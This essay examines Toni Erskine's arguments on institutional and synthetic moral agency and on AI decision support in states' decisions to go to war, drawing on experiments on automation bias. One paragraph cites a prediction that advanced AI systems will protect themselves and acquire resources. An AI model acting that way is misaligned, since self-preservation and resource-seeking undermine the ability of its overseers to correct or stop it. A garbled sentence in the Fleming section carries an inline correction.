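# Toni Erskine on AI, moral agency and the decision to go to war

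## States as bearers of moral responsibility for war

Toni Erskine is Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University, where she directed the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs from 2018 to 2023. Her work combines international relations with moral philosophy. Since 2001 she has argued that organisations, including states, can have moral duties of their own, and more recently she has asked how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the way states carry out those duties. The Australian Institute of International Affairs profile *Professor Toni Erskine* lists her as chief investigator of "Anticipating the Future of War", a research project on AI and decisions to use force, funded by an Australian Government Defence grant.

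Most writing on the ethics of military AI concerns weapons, such as drones, robotic guns and software that picks targets. Erskine writes about an earlier step, the resort to force, meaning a state's decision whether and when to start a war or military intervention. *Computer says, “war”* (2026), which Erskine wrote with Steven Miller of Harvard's Belfer Center, is also about this decision.

The just war tradition, a centuries-old and still changing body of thought about the ethics of war, separates the decision to go to war from its conduct. *Jus in bello* covers conduct, including the duty to tell combatants from non-combatants. *Jus ad bellum* covers whether a state may go to war at all, and sets several conditions. The state must have a just cause, which since 1945 has usually meant defence against aggression and, more controversially, the protection of people in other states from mass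 atrocity. War must be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful means would achieve the same end. It must also have a reasonable chance of success, and the harm of the war as a whole must not outweigh the good it aims at. International law contains much of this. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers still dispute how far that exception covers an attack that a state only expects.

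Nearly all of these conditions require predicting what an enemy will do or what losses a war will bring, which makes AI attractive to governments. AI could enter the decision in two ways. In automated self-defence, a system responds to a perceived attack without waiting for a human decision, as a missile-defence battery or a program that retaliates against a cyber-attack might. A state could then be at war before any minister has chosen it. A decision-support system only gives predictions, diagnoses or recommendations to the people who decide. Erskine has concentrated on decision support because it looks more innocent and because people formally keep control.

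On either route, somebody has the duty to hold back. Under *jus ad bellum*, that duty traditionally falls on the state, and this view needs more defence than it usually gets. Scholars of international relations often describe states as wanting, fearing and threatening, but few have asked whether an entity that can do those things can also be at fault.

### The argument for institutional moral agency

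Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, gives the argument at length. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Duties and blame make sense only if one directs them at a moral agent.
2. A moral agent is an entity that can deliberate, understand its actions and their probable outcomes, evaluate its reasons, and act on the result.
3. An entity need not be human to do these things.
4. Some formal organisations can do them as organisations, in a way that does not reduce to what their members do.
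5. Most states are organisations of this kind.
6. So most states are moral agents. They can have duties about going to war, and they can bear blame for breaking them.

In this argument, calling a state a "moral" agent classifies it without praising it. A state that launches a war of conquest is as much a moral agent as the state it attacks, which is why it can be blamed for the war.

Step 3 rests on two observations. Small children are human, yet nobody assigns them duties, so being human is not sufficient for moral agency. Whether it is necessary is more contentious. Erskine draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who pointed out in 1986 that human beings are themselves limited in their rationality, understanding, power to act, independence and unity. We still treat most adults as moral agents, so the threshold must be modest, and a critic cannot disqualify a government merely because its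 information is incomplete and its departments disagree.

The argument depends most on step 4. Erskine calls an organisation that meets this condition an institutional moral agent, and lists five features of such a body. It has a corporate identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities. It has a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a course different from the one some or even all of its members favour, and that lets the group reflect on its reasons. It has the means to carry out its decisions, as a state does through its army and civil service. It has an identity over time, so that France remains France when its president changes. Finally, it has a conception of itself as a unit, unlike a set of people who merely share a hair colour.

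A group's decision-making structure can lead it to decide on something that none of its members wants, which may sound mysterious. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work influenced this criterion (Erskine's version is less strict), has used cases with the following pattern. Suppose three ministers must judge whether a war would be permissible, and all three agree that it is permissible only if it meets three conditions.

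| | Just cause? | Last resort? | Proportionate? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minister B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the cabinet votes on the conclusion, it rejects the war unanimously. If its rules require it to vote on each condition and then draw the conclusion that follows, every condition passes by two to one and the cabinet finds the war permissible, although each minister believes the opposite. The ministers' judgements are still the only input to the cabinet's judgement, but knowing what each minister thinks about the war is not enough to predict the result, because it also depends on the procedure.

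This makes a corporate decision distinct from its members' opinions. It is not enough to make the cabinet a *moral* agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule to the same votes. But a spreadsheet could not notice that the result is perverse and change the rule. Erskine requires moral agents to have this capacity for reflection, and she finds it in institutional learning, in which an organisation reviews its past conduct and then makes lasting reforms to its own rules. For machines, the parallel requirement is what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the aims they act on.

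### Which bodies qualify

The account goes back to Erskine's article *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), published in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Calls to rescue distant strangers or protect the environment achieve little unless particular agents are responsible for answering them, so the first task is to identify the bodies that can deliberate and act. Erskine argues that these are often institutions rather than individuals. To bear a duty, however, an agent must also be in conditions that allow it to fulfil that duty. The article's test case is the "quasi-state", the political scientist Robert Jackson's term for a state that is sovereign in law but has little of the power that normally goes with sovereignty.

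Erskine distinguishes quasi-states from failed states. A quasi-state can be a moral agent with good excuses, because it can deliberate but lacks the resources or independence to do what one might ask of a stronger state. A failed state is no longer a corporate moral agent, because its decision-making structures have collapsed. In the notes to *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* (2010), Erskine directs any judgement about a failed state to the individuals and groups acting there.

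Transnational corporations and non-governmental organisations qualify as moral agents, as do most states. Erskine calls intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations "transient" moral agents, because deferring to their member states' sovereignty intermittently stops them from acting as one body. This description seems right, but it has the awkward result that when members of the Security Council block one another during a massacre, the United Nations may lack the capacity that would make it blameworthy for doing nothing. Blame would then have to go to the states that blocked action, and they may well deserve it.

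The G7, the G20 and "coalitions of the willing" such as the one that invaded Iraq in 2003 are not moral agents. They are informal groupings without a corporate decision-making procedure, so blame must fall on their members, which include states that are moral agents.

Dictatorships are a harder case. Erskine holds that the type of decision-making structure, democratic or otherwise, does not affect whether a state is a moral agent. This is plausible for a one-party state with ministries, committees and records. It is less plausible where one ruler decides everything, because it is hard to see how state policy could ever differ from that ruler's own view. Perhaps few regimes are like that, since even an autocrat depends on officials to gather information and carry out orders, and their procedures shape what reaches the autocrat.

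Erskine uses the term "moral agent of restraint" for any moral agent with a role or influence in starting or fighting wars. States are the main ones for decisions to go to war (*jus ad bellum*), and the United Nations and NATO are potential ones. She also includes soldiers, commanders, political leaders, and most adult citizens of liberal democracies, who can vote and protest. In her view, no machine currently qualifies.

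### Agents that cannot suffer

A moral agent has duties, while a moral patient is an entity to which others owe duties for its own sake. A baby, for example, is a patient but not an agent. Erskine considers states moral agents. She does not consider them patients, because she grounds moral patiency in the capacity to suffer, and a state has no feelings. It has value only through what it does for people, and no moral right to exist for its own sake.

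Treating states as moral agents but not moral patients is unusual. Kant took agents and patients to be the same class, while Bentham and others held that all agents are patients but that some patients, such as animals, are not agents. Peter French, from whom Erskine takes part of her account of corporate decisions, also disagrees with her here. Still, her position follows fairly readily if reasoning qualifies an entity for duties and suffering qualifies it for protection, since an entity that can reason may not be able to suffer.

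Punishing a state is difficult because the state cannot suffer, but the people who partly make it up can. *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* identifies three ways an attempt to punish a guilty state may go wrong, and its notes illustrate them with ordinary crime. Jailing a murderer's family simply because they are his family is guilt by association. Jailing them to hurt him is misdirected harm. Jailing the murderer, knowing that his children will be worse off without him, causes what Erskine calls overspill, which she thinks can be acceptable if it is proportionate.

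Erskine tentatively holds that conventional economic sanctions count as misdirected harm, while "smart" sanctions, insofar as they spare ordinary citizens, may cause only overspill. She rejects punitive war as morally incoherent when the guilt lies with the state as a body rather than with each of its members, because the people who die in it are not the entity that did the wrong.

Koons (2026) starts from the same theory of group agency, especially Pettit and Christian List's work, but concludes that punishment can be a just cause for war, at least when an international treaty organisation acts against one of its own member states. Koons also disputes the common assumption that the war itself is the punishment. If war is only the means of imposing a later penalty, civilian deaths look more like overspill than punishment. That would answer the charge of incoherence but not the question of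 proportionality, since war is a very destructive way to impose a penalty. So the claim that states are guilty agents does not settle what others may do to them, and Erskine's restrictive conclusion also depends on her claims about who gets hurt.

### Is the state really an agent?

The most familiar objection is that only individuals can be responsible, and that talk of a guilty state is shorthand for talk of guilty people. Erskine replies that waging war is necessarily a corporate act. No individual can declare war, levy taxes for it and send an army except through an organisation, and an account that lists only individual contributions will be "radically incomplete". The three ministers illustrate her point, since each sincerely judged the war impermissible. One can blame each for a mistaken vote on one or two conditions, or for going along with a bad procedure, but it is hard to blame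 any of them for the judgement that the war was justified.

An individualist may answer that the ministers chose the procedure and could have resigned. This is a fair reply, and it may account for all the responsibility in a cabinet of three, but it accounts for much less in a state whose procedures were developed over a century by thousands of officials, many of them now dead. Larry May, for example, takes an intermediate position, attributing collective responsibility to individuals together with the relations among them, without adding the group as a further agent. Erskine concedes in the notes to the 2010 article that her own stronger position is uncommon among philosophers.

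Others have worried that a state has no mind. Alexander Wendt, who did more than anyone to make international relations scholars take the agency of states literally, wrote in 1999 that "states are people too". By 2004 he feared that, without an account of collective consciousness, his theory yielded only an "impoverished and truncated" kind of person. Erskine replies that consciousness is not among the capacities in step 2, so its absence cannot count against a state's moral agency. In her view, theorists who look for it are trying to make states resemble human beings unnecessarily. *AI and the future of IR* calls this tendency regressive, and a conference paper, *Moral Agents, ‘Living Machines’, but Not People* (2026), makes the same case for an "unapologetically non-human" account of agency.

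Whether this reply works depends on the purpose of blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that collectives without an inner life fail an essential condition of moral agency in Kant's sense, though they may be moral agents in a weaker sense, and that critics find the Kantian condition too strict. A state is a poor target for blame that aims at remorse, but if the aim is to get an agent to see that it did wrong and act differently, a state that can hold an inquiry and rewrite its rules is a reasonable target. Erskine needs only this second aim. She accepts that, as a result, she can no longer exclude machines from moral agency on the ground that they feel nothing.

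The political theorist Sean Fleming offers a subtler challenge. He agrees that states can be responsible but denies that they must be agents to be responsible. *Moral agents and legal persons* (Fleming 2017) contrasts theories like Erskine's, which he calls agential, with the "functional" theory common among international lawyers, on which a state acts vicariously through individuals, as a client does through a lawyer. States would then be "moral principals". His later book *Leviathan on a Leash* develops this idea from Thomas Hobbes. *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* explains that Hobbes thought even a bridge could have rights and obligations if someone had the authority to act in its name. The state is like a character in a play. It does nothing itself, but subjects authorise representatives who act in its name, and it passes the benefits and burdens back to its subjects.

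Fleming's account has advantages. It explains, without assuming any corporate will or intention, why treaties and debts outlive the government that signed for them. It also applies easily to dictatorships. In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming attributes the atrocities of Argentina's last military regime to Argentina because a substantial number of its subjects probably accepted the regime as legitimate. The account also leads to a different conclusion about states without working institutions. Fleming holds that Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist under annexation because representatives still spoke for them, so such a state could presumably still owe money. Erskine, by contrast, insists that organisations are genuine moral agents rather than just a useful fiction.

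For settling the bill after a war, Fleming's theory seems to me-free metaphysics at a lower price.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "For settling the bill after a war, Fleming's theory does the job with fewer assumptions."]

The comparison is closer before a war. Somebody has to weigh last resort and proportionality, and on Fleming's account only the state's representatives can do so. This is simple when the representative is a single person, but when it is a cabinet or a parliament, the puzzle of the three ministers recurs within that body. Fleming reads Hobbes as treating an assembly as a "fictional actor", but this label does little to solve the puzzle. The dispute does not affect Erskine's warning that leaders may shift their responsibility on to a machine, which doesn't require a corporate agent. It does affect her warning that AI could weaken a state's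 own capacity to learn, which requires the state to be such an agent, or at least has to be restated as claims about how governments work.

### Whether blaming the state excuses its leaders

Erskine denies that a state's guilt makes its president less guilty. Individuals remain responsible for their own contributions to what the state does, and a leader's contribution is unusually large because the office brings intelligence reports, influence and weapons that no private person has. She applies this point to France's conduct over the genocide in Rwanda, for which she would blame the French state, the French government and many individuals at once.

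On this reasoning, one party's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. If two people together push a car off a cliff, and neither could have moved it alone, each is responsible for the whole act. The Nuremberg tribunal's conviction of German leaders for waging aggressive war did not release Germany from paying reparations.

Erskine acknowledges that people do not always reason this way. She cites the political scientist Michael Barnett on officials who "democratize" blame, naming so many other guilty parties that their own share shrinks to a "meaningless fraction". A leader can also blame the state to reduce their own share, and people do make this excuse even though it is a bad one.

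## What a machine would need before it could bear moral duties

If a state can bear duties and blame without feeling anything, a machine's lack of consciousness cannot by itself disqualify it. *AI and the future of IR* therefore introduces the term "synthetic moral agent" for a machine, so far hypothetical, that would meet the conditions for moral agency. Erskine avoids "artificial moral agent", the term other writers often use, because it may suggest a less than genuine agent, and because people and organisations are partly artificial too. A prime minister, for example, has powers that come only with the office.

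Machines already gather information, choose between options and act on the result. Reflection, the remaining condition, is harder for them, so Erskine's case against present systems rests almost entirely on it.

### Reflexive autonomy

A machine would have reflexive autonomy, in Erskine's sense, if it could evaluate and revise the code and algorithms its makers gave it, could genuinely choose to do otherwise, and acted on its own reasons. Until then it remains a tool, and its plans and preferences are those of its engineers, programmers and operators.

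Military writers usually mean much less by "autonomous". The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, can find a target, track it, fire and assess the damage without human intervention, and the US Navy describes it as doing so "autonomously". But the Phalanx cannot consider whether the ship is worth defending. Operating without human help is not a sign of moral agency, or of any agency, since tornadoes do it too, as the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies*.

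Reflexive autonomy also differs from freedom from outside constraint. Erskine's example is a soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian. The soldier is a moral agent because she can see that the order is wrong, but we might excuse her for obeying it. A quasi-state that lacks the means to act is in a similar position. Nobody is coercing the Phalanx, but it isn't a moral agent, so it can't be blamed and needs no excuse.

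### How it would differ from people and states

A machine that passed this test would still be an unfamiliar kind of agent. Four of Erskine's points of comparison matter most for war.

| | Human being | Institution, such as a state | Synthetic agent (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it made of? | A living body | People, plus rules, procedures and a culture | Silicon and software |
| Do social norms move it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
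| Can it suffer? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it contain moral patients? | It is one | Yes, its members | No |

The difference in the last row affects punishment. Sanctions on a guilty state can hurt the people in it, whereas a synthetic agent has no members to hurt. Punishing the machine could still harm others, such as an elderly person it had been looking after.

Erskine concludes that synthetic agents would not be moral patients, and she cites John Danaher and Erica Neely among those who disagree. She also shows how readily people see suffering in machines. In one military test, a robot built like a stick insect cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it.

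The row on social norms is the weakest. Erskine argues that an algorithm holds a snapshot of its makers' norms, while people and states live among norms that keep changing. But a synthetic moral agent could, by definition, revise what it started with, so it is unclear why its grasp of norms should stay fixed. Her argument about motive is better. She says a machine might know a norm well and have no wish to be seen conforming to it.

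### Expecting human restraint from a machine

The requirements for moral agency matter because people can assign duties to an entity that cannot discharge them, an error Erskine calls misplaced responsibility. People can make this error with present machines, which are not moral agents. In future, they could make a different error by building a synthetic moral agent and assuming that it would hold back in war for the same reasons people do.

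Some of those reasons depend on being human. Soldiers may feel sympathy for the enemy, want the approval of a community that condemns atrocities, or spare prisoners in the hope that the other side will do the same. A synthetic agent would have no empathy, little concern for its standing and no fear of pain. It would owe restraint to human beings without being owed any in return. Erskine grants that it would also feel no hatred, and so might be less tempted to commit atrocities.

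Erskine's argument about reciprocity is too quick, because an agent needs only goals that the other side can frustrate to have a stake in a bargain. Véliz discusses the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources to achieve their goals. She denies that this would amount to moral motivation, but such a machine would have something to lose and could have reason to keep a truce. Erskine's modest conclusion still holds, because nobody can infer from a machine's ability to reason that it will care about what people care about. Véliz also cites Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

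Erskine makes the same argument against proposals for weapons that are both autonomous and reliably ethical. Her main example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who tried to design unmanned systems that would comply with international law and the ideals of the just war tradition. If the machine remains bound by its programming, it is not autonomous in the sense that matters, but if it is reflexively autonomous, it can choose to break the rules. *AI and the future of IR* therefore describes the project as bordering on conceptual incoherence. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that attempts to build ethics into machines presuppose a flawed understanding of ethics.

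Arkin could accept the first alternative, since a weapon that dependably followed the law would be valuable even if it were only a tool. The second alternative is also less damaging than it looks. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) discusses what Martin Luther reputedly said when he refused to recant, "Here I stand; I can do no other". On List's reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. An agent can be free to do wrong and still be very unlikely to do it, which is why armies trust some officers more than others, but nobody can guarantee in advance that an autonomous agent will behave well.

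In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Jen Semler argues that certain decisions should be reserved for human beings even if engineers produce machines that are competent and reliable moral reasoners. Semler argues this because the machines would feel nothing and would differ from us in moral status, which affects both relationships and responsibility. This argument would hold even if Erskine's fears about restraint proved unfounded.

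### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Véliz argues that "moral zombies", hypothetical creatures that behave just as we do but have no experiences, could not be moral agents. In her view, one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so its "values" are only items on a list and it cannot act for moral reasons. She does not claim that feeling is sufficient. Psychopaths feel pain and are often intelligent, but she thinks their lack of moral emotions may keep them from being full moral agents.

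Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that moral understanding always extends beyond one's own experience. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. A man can understand why the treatment of women at work matters without having experienced it. Véliz can answer that the people in both examples have at least felt something, which gives them a starting point. Semler asks why an agent would need that starting point if it knows that pain is bad, can explain why its action was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. Semler's argument is stronger, but it is partly speculative because, as Semler admits, no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

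To adopt Véliz's requirement, Erskine would have to either explain how a state could meet it or give up the claim that states are moral agents. One possible explanation is that a state responds to moral reasons only because it contains people who feel. This exposes a gap in her argument, because the example of the state would then show only that an agent need not be conscious as a unit, and would leave open whether something with no consciousness anywhere in it, such as a synthetic agent, could be a moral agent. Erskine notes this difference when she compares states with synthetic agents, but she uses it to discuss punishment and not to test the inference from states to machines.

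List considers the point in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where he treats organisations as AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware. He allows that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do. He thinks this doesn't matter as long as the organisation as a whole responds, because different mechanisms can produce the same capacity. That position is reasonable, but it assumes that some mechanism without feeling could produce that capacity, which Véliz denies. Semler's argument is useful to Erskine here because it does not depend on organisations.

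Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower threshold in 2004. On their account, an agent interacts with its environment, acts without constant outside direction and adapts through experience. It is morally *accountable* if it is the source of some good or evil, while moral *responsibility* also requires the right intentional states. They called the result "mind-less morality". Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame. Much of this dispute is about words, but Erskine needs the stricter usage. If investigators of a war traced the fatal recommendation to a program, they would know where the error arose but would still have to decide whom to blame.

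### Whether people and states would pass

Read literally, Erskine's test would exclude human beings, because nobody can inspect and rewrite their own neurons. A program that rewrote its code to hit a target someone else had set would come closer to passing, but it would plainly not be a moral agent. The requirement makes more sense if it concerns an agent's aims and rules instead of its neurons or code. States then meet it fairly well, since they can amend their constitutions, and people meet it less formally when they give up a prejudice or a career.

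Whether a machine has "reasons of its own" depends mainly on whether it can revise its values, since their origin cannot settle the question. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes their values from outside and they cannot critically revise them. But everyone gets their first values from outside. List observes that a judge who holds a defendant responsible does not ask whether the defendant controlled the whole process that formed their character. Parents help to make their children who they are, and we do not usually blame them for what those children do as adults.

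List thinks some AI systems could have free will, even though computers follow algorithms. In his account, an entity has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. A computer's circuits may allow only one next state, but at the level of goals and choices the same system may have several courses open to it, just as a person may even if neurons obey deterministic laws. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgements, and in 2021 List thought existing systems fell well short of that.

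Erskine follows O'Neill in setting a modest threshold for moral agency in people, and consistency requires the same threshold for machines. A machine would have to revise some of its aims some of the time, and do so for reasons. It should not have to be freer of its programming than people are of their upbringing.

### What language models have shown

Erskine and Miller argue that present systems lack much more than reflexive autonomy. In January 2026 they wrote that large language models seem to deliberate, exercise judgement, understand and reflect on themselves, but "possess none of these capacities". A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, so they don't consider its false answers mistakes. In their view, such models "always make things up", and the output sometimes happens to match reality.

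Results in mathematics were already strong evidence against this claim when it was made. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, and each answer had to be a full proof, which human graders checked.

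The Olympiad models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without proof-checking software to correct them, so one cannot credit such software with finding the truth and the models only with guessing. A system that predicts symbols may also do other things. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs may help a system predict text. For example, a system that can follow a proof is better placed to predict its last line.

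Erskine and Miller are wrong to treat correct answers as coincidences. Their denial that models exercise judgement also looks too sweeping, at least if judgement means weighing reasons and reaching sound conclusions. Their warning that fluent prose can be false still holds, especially for questions that no proof checker can settle.

None of this shows moral agency. The organisers of the Olympiad chose the problems, and the models solved them. Finding such a proof takes advanced reasoning, but it does not involve questioning whether the contest is worth entering. Véliz's moral example of such questioning is a killer robot that considers the consequences of its actions and becomes a pacifist. Her 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons now looks weak, since a user can argue a language model out of a position. But a change of position within one conversation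 is a weak sign of reflexive autonomy. If the next conversation starts from the same aims as before, the argument has had no lasting effect on the model.

Better evidence of reflexive autonomy would be a system that changed one of its standing aims, could give its reasons, kept to the change later, and had not simply been rewarded in training for making it. Recent philosophical work does not supply such a test. Formosa and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot revise their basic values, but they base this on how developers build the systems. Their description of models confined to "pre-programmed objectives" fits the systems of 2026 less well than older ones. They also leave open that future systems might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. Erskine's conclusion that no present machine qualifies is therefore reasonable, but it rests more on the absence of evidence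 for reflexive autonomy than on proof that machines lack it.

Véliz also has a practical reason for caution. If we wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it has no bearing on what the machines can do. The concern also has less force under Erskine's account of shared responsibility, in which a minister who went to war on the advice of a genuine synthetic moral agent would be no less to blame than one who relied on a human adviser.

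## How relying on AI advice could make war seem more permissible

AI can affect a decision about war without being a moral agent. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Erskine argues that existing systems can change how leaders deliberate and whether they see themselves as responsible for what follows. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations, Erskine distinguishes two risks. The first is misplaced responsibility, here the illusion that a machine has taken over the duty to hold back. The second is predicted permissibility, which arises when a forecast makes leaders more certain than they should be that a war would be justified. Either could lead a government to break the rules on going to war even if it sincerely accepts them.

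### Trusting a machine and hiding behind it

Leaders can gradually shift responsibility for a war onto an AI system. Suppose a government consults a machine-learning system that has found patterns in more data than any analyst could read. The system recommends a strike, but its workings are opaque, so no official can explain the recommendation. Officials may then show automation bias, which Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use automated systems, describes as a tendency "to disregard or not search for contradictory information" once a computer has supplied an answer. Cummings also warns that people come to see the system as an agent with a will of its own, which creates a "moral buffer" between them and their actions. This buffer makes a leader feel less responsible for a war, and so gives the leader less reason to keep looking for an alternative.

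Erskine illustrates this with the Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret designed for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea and exported to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. It can find, track and shoot a target on its own, but in its current form it will not fire until an operator has typed a password into a nearby computer and then given a manual command. If operators habitually accept the turret's choice of target, they decide each shot in name only, and may come to feel that they are just carrying out instructions.

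An operator could make either of two mistakes about the turret without making the other. One is to trust it too much, believing that it never misidentifies anyone and so never checking, while still knowing who is doing the killing. The other is to treat it as responsible, checking every target with care but still believing that the turret made the decision and should take the blame. A prime minister might even think poorly of a forecasting system and still be glad to have it, because "the system advised it" will sound good at an inquiry. Better data on error rates would help the operator who never checks, but would make no difference to the prime minister.

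Erskine sees no reason why institutions should be less prone to automation bias than individuals, but there are some. A cabinet usually has more time than a turret operator, and its members often gain by finding fault with one another's evidence. On the other hand, ministers have more to gain from blaming a machine than a turret operator does, and an organisation can make deferring to it part of its procedures.

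A harder problem for Erskine is that deferring to AI leads to war only if the AI's advice supports war. A government that relied too much on a system that tended to advise against war would be too slow to fight. So she needs some reason to expect the errors to be mostly in favour of war. One possible reason is that a leader who already wants a war can cite a favourable forecast and ignore an unfavourable one. Another is that a false alarm calls for a response, while the absence of a warning leaves things as they are. These reasons make her conclusion plausible for some governments in some crises, but they don't show that AI advice has this effect in general.

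### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice on a military task. Participants saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The survey described the source of the recommendation, either an AI system or a human analyst, as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among the best informed.

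In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could verify the answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all trials, including those where the advice was right. Counting only trials where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials.

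The civilians' result may look worse than it was, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. They got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance with two possible answers, while the cadets got 77%. But the gap between the groups remains when Kahn and colleagues account for practice scores. They also acknowledge that a participant who rejected correct advice may have been confident in the first answer. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference.

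Military personnel in Israel were also more suspicious of AI advice than deferential to it. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 of them in two experiments. They were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

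Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a small sample of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate profiles whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.68 when humans kept some control over the AI and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest toll lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. One officer demanded accuracy above 95% from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", and so did not see the machine itself as responsible.

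The officers in Lushenko's experiment imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary, so despite the paper's title, the experiment does not concern the decision to start a war. Lushenko also notes that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded commanders will bundle decisions and defer excessively to AI, keeping at best an "illusion of human control".

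Aversion to algorithms does not guarantee restraint either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output.

These studies suggest that automation bias supports Erskine's argument less than she supposes, at least among people with military training. But her most distinctive claim, that people feel less responsible after taking a machine's advice, is still largely untested because the studies' results concern only trust and compliance.

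### How a forecast becomes a justification

Predicted permissibility can mislead even a leader who accepts full responsibility for the decision. Erskine worries that AI brings "certainty and singularity" to judgements that have neither. Leaders may begin to see an estimate as a fact, and let one answer displace others that reasonable people might defend.

Ministers could misjudge proportionality if they see a forecast without its uncertainty. In an invented example, a system forecasts 4,000 deaths from a war when its data are compatible with anything from 500 to 60,000. If the briefing paper gives only the first figure, ministers will weigh the war's expected benefits against 4,000 deaths. They could make a similar error about last resort, because a forecast that sanctions have a 20% chance of working does not assess a concession that nobody asked the system to consider.

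With threats, the error can be very large. Suppose 1 in 100 tense situations leads to an attack, and a warning system catches 90% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 5% of situations where no attack is coming. Over 10,000 situations, the results would be as follows.

| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

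Of the 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. The system catches 90% of attacks, but peaceful situations are so much more common that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. A minister who hears "90%" may easily mistake it for the chance that the enemy is about to strike.

This would be disastrous for anticipatory self-defence. A state that struck at every alarm would attack more than five countries that had no plans to attack it for each one that did. Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who in the 1840s required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A 15% chance of an attack falls far short of that standard. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for an alarm to be even as likely to be right as wrong.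 The state might also never discover its mistake, because striking first prevents anyone from seeing whether the attack would have come.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 15%, which is ample reason to put forces on alert or call the other government. When the system gives no alarm, the estimated chance falls to about 0.1%. The system's most dependable output is therefore evidence for restraint, which a leader who distrusts algorithms would disregard.

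Forecasting of this kind has already been tried in war. Between 2019 and 2021, a unit of US special forces intelligence officers and Silicon Valley contractors developed Raven Sentry, which looked for correlations between past violence in Afghanistan and sources such as weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. It reportedly predicted when and where insurgents would attack, and how many people they would kill, with 70% accuracy.

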